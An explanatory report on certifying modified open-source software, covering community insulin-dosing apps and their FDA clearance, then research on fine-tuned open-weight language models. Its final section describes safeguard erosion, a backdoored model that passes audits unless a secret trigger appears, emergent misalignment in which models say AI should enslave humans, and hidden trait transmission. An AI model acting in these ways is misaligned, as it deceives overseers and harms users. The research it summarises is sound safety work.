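Controlled tests are the quickest way to study a specific danger. A car may drive for months without meeting a stopped vehicle in its lane, but a tester can put a dummy car on a track and repeat the situation many times a day. By the same arithmetic as before, 59 successful stops in a row would show with 95% confidence that the fork fails less than 5% of the time under those conditions. That is a weak standard for motorway driving, but a fork that failed it would be easy to reject. The regulator would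 still need data from real roads, because the test wouldn't show how often drivers meet stopped vehicles or how often an attentive driver would brake in time.

Aviation offers a careful way to collect such data. Chenoweth and colleagues recommend that the US Air Force try new third-party parts on aircraft with three or four engines, fitting them to only one engine per aircraft so that the other engines can keep it flying if a part fails. A car has no spare steering system, but a maintainer could first release a new version to a few trained drivers who keep their hands on the wheel. They would drive too few miles to measure the effect on deaths, but they could catch common faults before thousands of people installed the update.

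## Community software that won approval

People with diabetes have written software that reads a glucose sensor and controls an insulin pump, and the FDA has cleared two products based on one of their programs. This is the strongest case for certifying community software, because volunteers wrote the original code and a wrong dose of insulin can kill. But each clearance went to an organisation that tested its own copy of the code and is responsible for it, and neither clearance covers the versions that volunteers publish.

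### How the software doses insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, while too much causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which in severe cases leads to seizures, unconsciousness or death.

An automated insulin system combines a pump, a sensor worn on the body and a program that sets the dose. The main community programs are OpenAPS; Loop, which runs on an iPhone; and AndroidAPS, which runs the OpenAPS dosing method on an Android phone. Nate Racklyeft and Pete Schwamb wrote the first version of Loop, according to an abstract listed by Stanford Health Care. The American Diabetes Association says people used open-source systems for years before companies sold automated ones.

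The first cleared product, Tidepool Loop, uses the same algorithm as Loop. Its clearance documents, which Innolitics reproduces, describe a cycle that can repeat every five minutes:

1. The sensor sends a glucose reading to the phone.
2. The program predicts the user's glucose over the next six hours. It uses recent readings, the insulin already delivered, the carbohydrates the user has entered and personal settings, such as how far one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose.
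3. It compares the prediction with the user's target range and safety limit.
4. It tells the pump to raise, lower or stop the steady background flow of insulin.

The user still has to enter each meal and confirm any larger dose that the program recommends.

Suppose the safety limit is 75 mg/dL and the user's glucose is 130. If the program predicts a fall to 70 in two hours, it stops the insulin now. The threshold is higher for later parts of the prediction. With a target range of 100 to 115, it stays at 75 for the first three hours, then rises to 107.5, the middle of the range, by the sixth hour.

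The core of the software is a predictive control algorithm, not a learned model. Engineers wrote its rules, and a tester who knows the inputs and settings can work out why it gave a particular dose, whereas nobody can explain an output of openpilot's neural network this way.

An insulin user also has more time than a driver to respond when the software stops working. If the program stops the insulin by mistake, glucose usually rises slowly and the user has an hour or more to notice, while a driver whose software stops braking at 80 miles per hour may have two seconds.

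### The 2019 warning

In May 2019 the FDA warned patients not to use unauthorised diabetes devices, after receiving a report that one patient needed medical attention for an insulin overdose. An FDA spokeswoman said the patient survived, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019).

The dosing program may not have caused the overdose. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019), the patient had an authorised sensor, but an unauthorised device was using its own algorithm to convert the sensor's signal into glucose values. If those values were too high, even a faultless dosing program would have given too much insulin.

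The FDA's main objection was that nobody had shown that the parts of these systems worked safely together, although it had generally approved the parts individually. The same objection applies to a device that sends steering commands to a car that the device's maker has never tested.

The agency accused some manufacturers of marketing devices illegally, but it did not accuse patients of breaking the law by building their own systems. It acknowledged that patients might build them out of preference or to save money, but advised them to talk to their doctors and use only devices it had reviewed.

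### The CREATE trial

The best evidence that a community system works comes from CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which assigned 44 people to an open-source system and 53 to a pump and sensor without automated dosing. About half were children aged 7 to 15. The open-source group used a modified version of AndroidAPS 2.8 with one model of pump and one model of sensor.

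The main measure was time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In the last two weeks of the 24-week trial, the open-source group averaged 71.2%, up from 61.2% at the start. The other group fell from 57.7% to 54.5%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day.

That is a large benefit, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute to other causes. Participants knew which system they were using, which could have changed how carefully they managed their diabetes. Dana Lewis, a co-author, also helped create OpenAPS. But sensors recorded the outcome automatically, so participants and researchers had little opportunity to distort it.

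The safety results are encouraging but weaker. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, and two people left the open-source group because of connection problems. However, 44 people using a system for 24 weeks amounts to only about 20 person-years. By the same arithmetic as for road deaths, the true rate of severe events could still be as high as about 15 per 100 person-years.

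The CREATE trial also provides little evidence about other community programs. *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* compares AndroidAPS with Loop when no meals are entered into the software. The pigs' glucose was in range 58% of the time with AndroidAPS and 35% with Loop. At lunch, it was low 1.4% of the time with AndroidAPS and 10% with Loop. Loop is designed for users to enter their meals, so the test put it at a disadvantage. Even so, two open-source programs with the same purpose performed very differently, and a regulator could not have used CREATE to clear Loop.

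### Separate classes for sensors, pumps and software

A community that writes only dosing software can't easily apply for approval of a whole insulin system, because it doesn't make the pump or the sensor. The FDA removed this obstacle by creating a separate class for each part.

| Part | FDA's name for the class | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Integrated continuous glucose monitor | Sends glucose readings to other devices |
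| Pump | Alternate controller enabled pump | Receives, carries out and confirms dosing commands |
| Dosing software | Interoperable automated glycemic controller | Calculates doses and commands the pump |

The Dexcom G6 was the first sensor in its class, according to T1D Exchange, a diabetes research organisation. Older sensors were in the FDA's riskiest class and needed full approval. The first program in the software class was Control-IQ, from the pump maker Tandem, which applied in July 2019 and received a decision that December. Later programs could seek clearance by comparison with one already in the class.

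The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires makers of dosing software to supply clinical data from the kind of people who will use it, and to show in a study that those people can operate it safely. Makers must also specify how well a sensor or pump has to perform before the software may connect to it. The software may normally take readings only from sensors, and command only pumps, that the FDA has cleared in the matching device classes. Treatment must remain safe if the connection drops.

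Two of the requirements address problems from the openpilot investigation. The software must log its commands, alarms, faults and lost connections so that an investigator can reconstruct what happened. Its maker must also agree in advance with the pump and sensor makers on who will handle complaints, investigate failures and report injuries. No rule requires the maintainers of an openpilot fork to make such an agreement with comma.ai or the carmaker.

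### From Loop to Tidepool Loop

Tidepool, a nonprofit organisation in California, announced in 2018 that it would seek clearance for a version of Loop. The FDA received its application on 17 December 2020 and cleared Tidepool Loop on 23 January 2023. The FDA found the app substantially equivalent to Control-IQ, though Control-IQ predicts glucose only 30 minutes ahead and can give correction doses without asking the user.

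The biggest change from the community version was that Tidepool, as the approval holder, became responsible for the product. It must report injuries to the FDA, and the rules it lists as applying to its work also cover corrections, removals from the market and recalls. Volunteers who publish code have none of these duties.

Tidepool also defined a specific design for the product, and it has to review, approve and document every change to that design, including changes too small to require FDA review. It needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Users of the community version build the app themselves from published code, so they can alter the algorithm and install the result the same evening.

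The cleared app also gives users less freedom over settings. They cannot set the bottom of the target range below 87 mg/dL or the safety limit below 67 mg/dL, and the app warns them before they reach either figure. Community Loop allowed settings outside these bounds. The cleared app requires a prescription, initial settings from a clinician and a training course on the phone.

Tidepool then had to show that its engineering was sound. It listed the hazards it could foresee and traced each one to a feature that controls it. It watched 51 people use the app in simulated conditions and paid for outside security testing. It identified every piece of software in the product, including the open-source parts. More than 2,900 automated tests ran on each new build.

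Volunteers could copy some of this. Comma.ai already runs automated tests on its releases, and many of Tidepool's tests needed only simulated pumps and sensors. Volunteers would find it much harder to keep up the paperwork and complaint handling for as long as people use the product. Tidepool has made this a little easier by publishing its regulatory filings.

### The study behind the clearance

For the clearance, Tidepool relied on an observational study of people using community Loop at home without supervision, not on CREATE, which tested a different program. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) reported six months of results for 558 new users. The larger study in the FDA filing enrolled 1,127 people, of whom 872 were eligible and took part, and collected 483 person-years of data.

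Many of them had used Loop in ways that Tidepool Loop would not allow. Tidepool therefore also analysed the 175 people who were at least six years old, used one of two named insulins and kept their settings within the new limits at least 90% of the time.

| | New Loop users | Existing Loop users | People who fitted Tidepool Loop's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 606 | 266 | 175 |
| Time in range at the start | 67% | 78% | 62% |
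| Time in range during the study | 73% | 79% | 70% |
| Severe lows per 100 person-years, before Loop | 181.5 | not given | 192.0 |
| Severe lows per 100 person-years, during the study | 22.6 | 14.2 | 42.3 |

The third group overlaps with the other two, and existing users were already on Loop when the study began.

Loop probably didn't cause all of the fall in severe lows from 192 to 42.3. The study had no control group, and the earlier figure covers only the three months before people started using Loop. People may try a new treatment because they have just had a bad few months, and many would have improved anyway.

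The figures for the 175 show signs of this. In the earlier three months, 26 of them had all 84 severe lows, and those 26 had 13 during the follow-up. The other 149 went from none to 10. Chance alone would produce some movement in both directions. In the full study, about 5% of Loop users had a severe low in their first three months, compared with 6% over three months in a registry of ordinary clinic patients. So the data give no sign that Loop made severe lows more common, but they are poor evidence that it made them four times rarer.

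Researchers and Tidepool staff reviewed the individual events. They judged that Loop had contributed to one of the 23 severe lows in the group of 175, and to four of the 24 among existing users. One new user had ketoacidosis, which they did not attribute to Loop.

The participants were also unusual. More than 85% had a degree or came from a household with one, about 70% had household incomes of at least $100,000, and all had chosen a system they had to set up themselves. They may be quicker than most people to spot a bad dose. The FDA shared this concern, and although it cleared the app, it planned to order a study of how the app performed in a broader group once it was on sale.

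By comparison, Tandem had supported Control-IQ with two randomised trials, of 168 and 101 people. The FDA evidently accepted weaker evidence of benefit from Tidepool when it came with many more users, an algorithm that reviewers could inspect and a promise of further data. A regulator that insisted on randomised trials might never have approved a nonprofit's product.

### What the clearance leaves out

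The FDA cleared a specific product from one organisation. The clearance does not cover community Loop, even though it shares an algorithm with the cleared product, or anything volunteers later add to Loop. It has no bearing on AndroidAPS or OpenAPS.

In Tidepool's own study, only 175 of the 872 participants, or one in five, had used community Loop in roughly the way that the cleared product permits. The rest were too young, used another insulin or preferred settings outside the permitted limits. A certificate for Tidepool Loop would not have covered what they were using.

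People still rely on the uncleared versions. *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control*, a case report on a hospital patient in China, states that none of the main commercial systems is approved or on sale there. Anyone there who wants automated dosing has to use a community system, most often AndroidAPS.

### A cleared app without a pump

For some time the clearance had no practical use because the interoperable pumps then on the market were cleared only for their makers' own dosing software. Medtronic and Insulet, two large pump makers, had been Tidepool's development partners, but neither took part in the launch, MedTech Dive reported. Medtronic had stopped work on a compatible pump, and Insulet was focusing on its own automated system.

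Separate classes therefore let an outsider apply for approval, but they don't oblige any manufacturer to cooperate. A pump maker with its own algorithm has little reason to support a rival's. Openpilot has avoided this problem because it works through systems carmakers already install, with or without their agreement.

Tidepool's code reached patients through DEKA, the inventor Dean Kamen's engineering company, which rewrote Tidepool Loop in a different programming language and put it inside its own pump. DEKA's version, DEKA Loop, is the closest thing to a fork of an approved program that later won its own approval.

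Tidepool's clearance did not carry over. DEKA had to apply for its own, and FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for DEKA Loop describes how it went about this. DEKA argued that its program behaved identically to Tidepool's, and that it could therefore rely on Tidepool's clinical study without running another. It tested this claim in several steps:

- It ran the corresponding pieces of both programs side by side, covering all of the code.
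- It gave both programs 25 fixed sets of inputs and compared their final doses and intermediate calculations. The recommended meal and correction doses matched completely, and the background rates matched to within 0.03% overall.
- It connected each program to a simulated human body and ran 15 day-long scenarios with meals, exercise, sensor errors and lost signals.
- It generated about a million random days and ran both programs through each one, which came to roughly 2,700 years of simulated use.

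The two programs gave equivalent results on 99.76% of the random days. DEKA examined all of the remaining days, about 2,400, and traced the differences to rounding. The two devices handle decimals slightly differently, so one program might calculate a glucose value just below a threshold and stop the insulin, while the other calculated a value just above it and kept delivering insulin.

This method shows convincingly that a copy is faithful, and it costs far less than a clinical trial, but it can't show that the original is safe. The FDA recognised that DEKA had inherited both the strengths and the gaps of Tidepool's evidence, and said it would order a post-market study of DEKA Loop too. Tidepool's own study had not started, because Tidepool Loop was still not on sale.

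The method also works only when the developer doesn't intend to change how the software behaves. A volunteer who improved Loop's response to meals would want it to give different doses, so a successful improvement would fail an equivalence test. The volunteer would then need new clinical evidence, which is the most expensive part of getting approval.

### On the market

Sequel Med Tech sells DEKA's pump and software as the twiist system. According to HME News' *Sequel Med Tech’s twiist now available nationwide*, the FDA cleared it in 2024, and a limited launch came before national sales. Close Concerns' *Sequel Med Tech and Senseonics expand US availability of twiist integration* reports that twiist first went on sale in July 2025 with an Abbott sensor, and that a second sensor, which lasts a year under the skin, became available across the United States in early 2026. About seven years had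 passed since Tidepool announced its plan.

The FDA first cleared the software only for people aged six or over with type 1 diabetes. DEKA also instructed people not to use it with several common diabetes drugs, including metformin, because nobody had tested the combination. Many people with type 2 diabetes take those drugs.

In October 2026 the FDA extended twiist's clearance to adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. The supporting trial followed 307 such adults for 13 weeks. Their average time in range rose from 57% to 73%, and none had severe hypoglycaemia, according to HCPLive's *Diabetes Dialogue* (2026). A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of joining a trial, but the attention and encouragement participants received are unlikely to explain the whole 16-point rise.

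A program that began as volunteers' code is now an ordinary medical product, and its makers have extended its approval step by step as they gathered evidence. No evidence published so far can show how often twiist causes rare, serious harm. The post-market study is the most likely source of an answer.

### Changes approved in advance

Software would be hard to maintain if every update needed a new clearance, so the FDA sometimes agrees to changes in advance. Tidepool's clearance included two written procedures for connecting new pumps and sensors, with the tests each device must pass. Howard Look, Tidepool's chief executive, told T1D Exchange that his organisation could add a pump or sensor without another application if it followed these procedures. A change that departed from them could still need a new application.

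The change-control plan is a formal version of this arrangement for devices that use AI. Tidepool's procedures served a similar purpose, but the 510k Database's *K203689 Tidepool Loop* lists the app as having no such plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of each change the maker intends to make
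- the methods for developing, testing and releasing it
- an assessment of its likely effects

The FDA reviews the plan with the device application. If it accepts both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again for each one. Rules on labelling and quality systems still apply (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating, and plans to retrain the model every year on records from more hospitals. The plan could commit the company to testing each new model on a fixed set of patients and releasing it only if it missed no more emergencies and raised no more false alarms than the old one. The FDA would know which tests each retrained model had to pass, even though it would not know in advance what the model would look like.

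This is an important step beyond approving a frozen product, because the approval covers versions that don't exist yet. But a company can make only the changes listed in its plan, and only by the agreed method, as the device developer StarFish Medical explains. The company generally has to apply again if the retrained model fails its tests or if it wants to use the model for a different kind of patient. The plan also relies on its tests to catch problems, but a model could pass on the fixed set of patients and still do badly at a hospital with different equipment.

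A volunteer probably could not use somebody else's plan. The FDA accepts a plan as part of one manufacturer's application and expects that manufacturer to carry out the changes under its own quality system. A fork's maintainers have no such application. DEKA's experience suggests the same conclusion. It sought its own clearance even though it had a faithful copy of a cleared program whose maker had agreed with the FDA on procedures for adding pumps.

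Volunteers can get a change to patients indirectly by offering it to the approval holder, which can test it, adopt it and release it as its own. If the change fits the holder's plan, patients might have it within weeks. But the holder decides which changes are worth making, and many people write forks because they disagree with the maker about that.

### Openpilot by the same route

A company could try to do for openpilot what Tidepool did for Loop. It would choose one release and a few car models, limit the settings, run a quality system and take responsibility for the result. Open-source code doesn't prevent this, and comma.ai would be the obvious candidate because it already has staff, customers and test equipment.

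Driving software would have a harder time producing this kind of evidence. A glucose sensor measures the outcome that matters every few minutes for every user, which is why the CREATE trial could show a clear benefit with 97 people in 24 weeks. Driving has no equivalent measure, because the failures that matter most are rare. Severe low blood sugar is also rare, and insulin researchers have little evidence on it.

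There is also no regulatory class for the company to apply under. Before Tidepool applied, the FDA had already set out what developers of dosing software must prove and what a pump must do when it receives a command. NHTSA has no such requirements for software that steers another manufacturer's car.

DEKA's method would carry over to openpilot in one case, where a developer moved an unaltered release to a new device. The developer could run the original and the ported version on the same recorded drives and compare every steering and braking command. As with Loop, the method would not work for a fork meant to behave differently.

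## What experiments show about modified open-weight models

DEKA could prove that its copy of Tidepool's program matched the original because it hadn't tried to change how the program behaved. People who fine-tune an AI model want it to behave differently, so a regulator needs to know whether the original's safety results still hold afterwards. Those results often don't hold for the language models behind chatbots. Even harmless training can weaken a model's safeguards, and training meant to make safeguards permanent failed in the broadest tests so far. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the original model has worked better, though that has gaps too.

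### Harmless training

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with fraud. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this training survives ordinary fine-tuning. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. The fine-tuning data came from public collections of everyday instructions and answers.

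The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had another model, GPT-4, score the answers from 1 to 5. This table shows the share of answers that got the worst score.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly (general instructions) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |
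| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The team used the officially recommended settings, so careless settings don't explain the Llama results. More aggressive settings generally did more damage. Some safeguards, such as those against malware and fraud, weakened more than most others, so a certifier who retested only a few kinds of request could easily miss the worst damage.

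Mixing 500 examples of refusals into the Alpaca training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. Using 1,000 examples brought no further improvement.

Later papers report similar results. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which training on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened safeguards. Screening tools can't catch such examples because they contain nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a finding that a Llama 2 chat model became less safe after training on primary-school maths problems. In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning still makes newer open-weight models more willing to give harmful answers, with very little loss of ability.

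Repeating the safety test after fine-tuning should catch most accidental safety problems, but it may not catch a dishonest modifier. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst kind of answer to only 4.2% of harmful requests, close to the original model's 1.8%. When the same requests included a secret trigger phrase, the rate was 63.3%. An auditor who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

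### Fine-tunes that people have published

The researchers in those experiments made the models themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. They compared eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four of Qwen3-1.7B with the originals, scoring each model from 0 to 100 on four properties.

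| Average change from the original, in points | Llama family | Qwen family |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

One of the eight Llama models is the version from before Meta trained the model to follow instructions, rather than a fine-tune, and it scored badly on safety. Without it, the average drops are about 3.1 points for harmful requests and only 0.6 for cyberattacks.

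The models behind these averages differed widely. Among the other seven Llama models, the score for refusing harmful requests ranged from 14.2 points below the original's to 6.2 above it. One Qwen fine-tune scored 18.5 points higher than its original, but also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The sample is small, covers only small models and favours well-documented ones, so we can't infer from it what a typical fine-tune does. But the results vary too much for a regulator to estimate a modified model's score by applying a standard deduction to the original's.

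Han and Takahashi found that regulators can't reliably avoid testing every version of a model by reading the task descriptions and safety notes that come with it, or by measuring how much its internals have changed. Some modified models represented refusal internally in almost the same way as the original but scored much worse overall.

Han and Takahashi also made a small patch from each original model that anyone can add to its fine-tuned versions without further training. It raised the Llama family's average score for refusing harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it, and barely changed the scores for harmless requests and knowledge. On the Qwen models, safety gains came with larger losses on other scores. The patch could help an honest developer, but the patched model would also need testing, and Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch would stop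 a determined attacker.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported a case in February 2025 and expanded on it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time.

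It also began to give alarming answers to ordinary questions, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans or giving violent or illegal advice to people who hadn't asked for any. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were "misaligned" in this way, compared with none from the original. The newer GPT-4.1 gave such answers about half the time. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

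Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. This makes inspection harder, because two training sets can contain identical code and have very different effects.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are closed models, but the effect also occurs in open-weight ones. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with two large Qwen models as well as the OpenAI ones. They used GPT-4o to score answers to the eight questions from Betley's work, where 100 is the best score.

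| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |

The secure-code column shows that training data can do some harm even when nothing is wrong with it, at least in the Qwen models. Costa and Vicente also gave the models 228 questions from a standard knowledge test and found no detectable loss of accuracy after the insecure-code training. A developer who tested only the model's knowledge would therefore have missed the harm.

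### Why testing the intended change isn't enough

Suppose a software company fine-tunes an open-weight model to write code in its house style. The training examples come from a supplier, and nobody has noticed that most of them contain flaws. A certifier tests the model's style and then its knowledge, and the model passes both tests.

A test of refusals might not reveal the problem either, because Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests. The certifier would have to ask ordinary questions about unrelated subjects, and the results would depend on how the questions were asked. Misaligned answers became more common when the researchers asked for replies in a format resembling code, even in models that had seemed fine under ordinary questioning. In another experiment, the bad behaviour appeared only when the user's message contained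 a particular trigger.

Inspecting the training data more carefully wouldn't always help. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, although a human inspector would have seen only lists of numbers.

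Aircraft engineers can usually tell whether a new bracket counts as a minor change because they know what it touches. Nobody can yet reliably judge whether a fine-tune is minor, so certification based only on tests of the intended change leaves out other effects that may be more dangerous than the ones tested.

Researchers have made some progress on predicting these effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varies a lot from question to question, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This might help testers choose better questions, but it falls far short of showing that a given fine-tune is harmless.

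However, most of the training sets were at least partly artificial, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. In one study they cite, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared, and a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it. The risk to a company whose data contain an occasional mistake is therefore lower than the main results suggest.

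### Safeguards built to last

Some developers have tried to train safeguards that survive modification. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened. They applied nine kinds of modification or attack, some harmless in intent and some malicious, and tried 40 settings for each.

They then picked the setting that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack might produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be useful to a criminal.

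All 21 models failed, with worst-case scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more compliant and more useful answers to harmful requests. Larger models were no safer. In smaller trials, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93.

The best result among the hardened models came from Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that simulates attacks during training. It lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But few people would choose to use the hardened model, because even before any attack it scored only about 18% on the knowledge and reasoning test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and the rest came from answers that weren't in the requested format.

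Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, but these worked no better against full-strength attacks. Results were better against a much weaker attack that used little harmful data and few training steps. After the team tuned a defence called Booster for that attack, it cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. So hardening may protect against some accidents and low-effort attacks, and a certificate could perhaps state how much modification a model withstands, just as safes are rated for how long they resist burglars' tools.

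Such a rating would have to come from someone other than the developer. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers proposing a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best defences last only several hundred steps.

### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

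Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the model from learning it in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents related to biological threats filtered out. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small AI model reviewed some of them. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of documents.

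The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one on questions about dangerous biology, and about as well on other subjects. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on biology papers related to the threat. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards withstood. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid a leading method that suppresses knowledge after training.

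This is the best result so far for a safeguard that has to withstand third-party modification. However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors, and a well-funded group could train for much longer. The attack used 300 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the models' original training data. The experiment shows that restoring the knowledge takes a lot of computation compared with removing a refusal, but not that it is impossible.

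Filtering also failed when someone supplied a passage containing the missing information, because the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered model. Adding the method that suppresses knowledge after training fixed this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This weakness matters more now that many AI systems can search the web, though a person who can find the passage may not need the model much.

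Another reason for caution is that the test questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge and don't measure whether anyone could make a weapon. The models were also far less capable than the best models of their size. Hossain and colleagues didn't test filtered models, so filtering hasn't been put through the same worst-case search that broke the other defences.

Filtering is also a decision for the original developer, since a fork's maintainer can't remove data from training that has already happened. It suits dangers that depend on specialist facts. Writing a convincing scam email requires no such facts, so it is hard to see what a developer would filter out to prevent it.

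### Testing the worst case before release

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards and estimated how dangerous the model would then be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers took the role of skilled attackers who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

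Further training brought the larger model's refusal rate for unsafe requests close to 0% without harming its general abilities. The team then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model. In hacking, extra training made little difference. Every version scored below o3 in competition-style challenges, and none could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

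OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its label for models that could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model didn't reach High either.

This kind of test comes closest to what a certificate for release to everyone would need, because its result doesn't depend on the safeguards surviving. But it only estimates the worst case and doesn't set an upper limit on the danger. Wallace and colleagues say that a larger and more varied training set, better software tools or restoring the filtered documents might have produced a more dangerous model. They also compared their modified model with unmodified rival open models, which understates what the rivals could do.

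The result can also go out of date, even though the weights stay the same, because attackers' tools and training methods improve. A model that fell short of High in 2025 might reach it with the methods of 2027. Part of OpenAI's case for release was that similar open models already existed. Wallace and colleagues warn that if every developer reasons this way, a series of small steps could lead to a dangerous model without any single release looking like a big step.

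OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet in the tests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model without the same reduction. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* removed far more of the relevant text, which may be why it had a clearer effect.

### Copies of copies

A certificate's conditions are useful only if they reach the person using the product. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the lineage of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model had 146 descendants over several generations, and many of their makers had no connection to IBM.

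In 15% of about 320,000 parent-and-child pairs, the child listed a different licence from its parent. Most of these changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the agreement. The most common replacements were two standard open-source licences with no such conditions. A user who reads only the child's licence would not learn about the original restrictions, whether or not the change was lawful.

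On average, a parent's model card, the page that describes what a model is for and how well it works, is about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of the child models' cards include wording that suggests software wrote them. A short card doesn't prove that a model is unsafe. Some developers may rely on the parent's card, but its test results are for the model before it was modified.

Many of the descendants are compressed copies, not fine-tunes. Developers often use quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Of the 18 models made directly from the IBM model, 13 were quantised copies. Merging several models into one is much less common. Han and Takahashi cite earlier work in which pruning, which compresses a model by deleting some of its weights, weakened safeguards. A certifier therefore shouldn't assume that a compressed copy behaves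 like the original, even if its maker didn't mean to change its behaviour. DEKA's method of running both programs on the same inputs would suit this case well.

### Accuracy in a fixed task

All of these experiments used language models, and most measured safeguards against misuse. None of them fine-tuned a model that drives a car or reads medical scans, so they can't show how often modifying such a model makes it less accurate.

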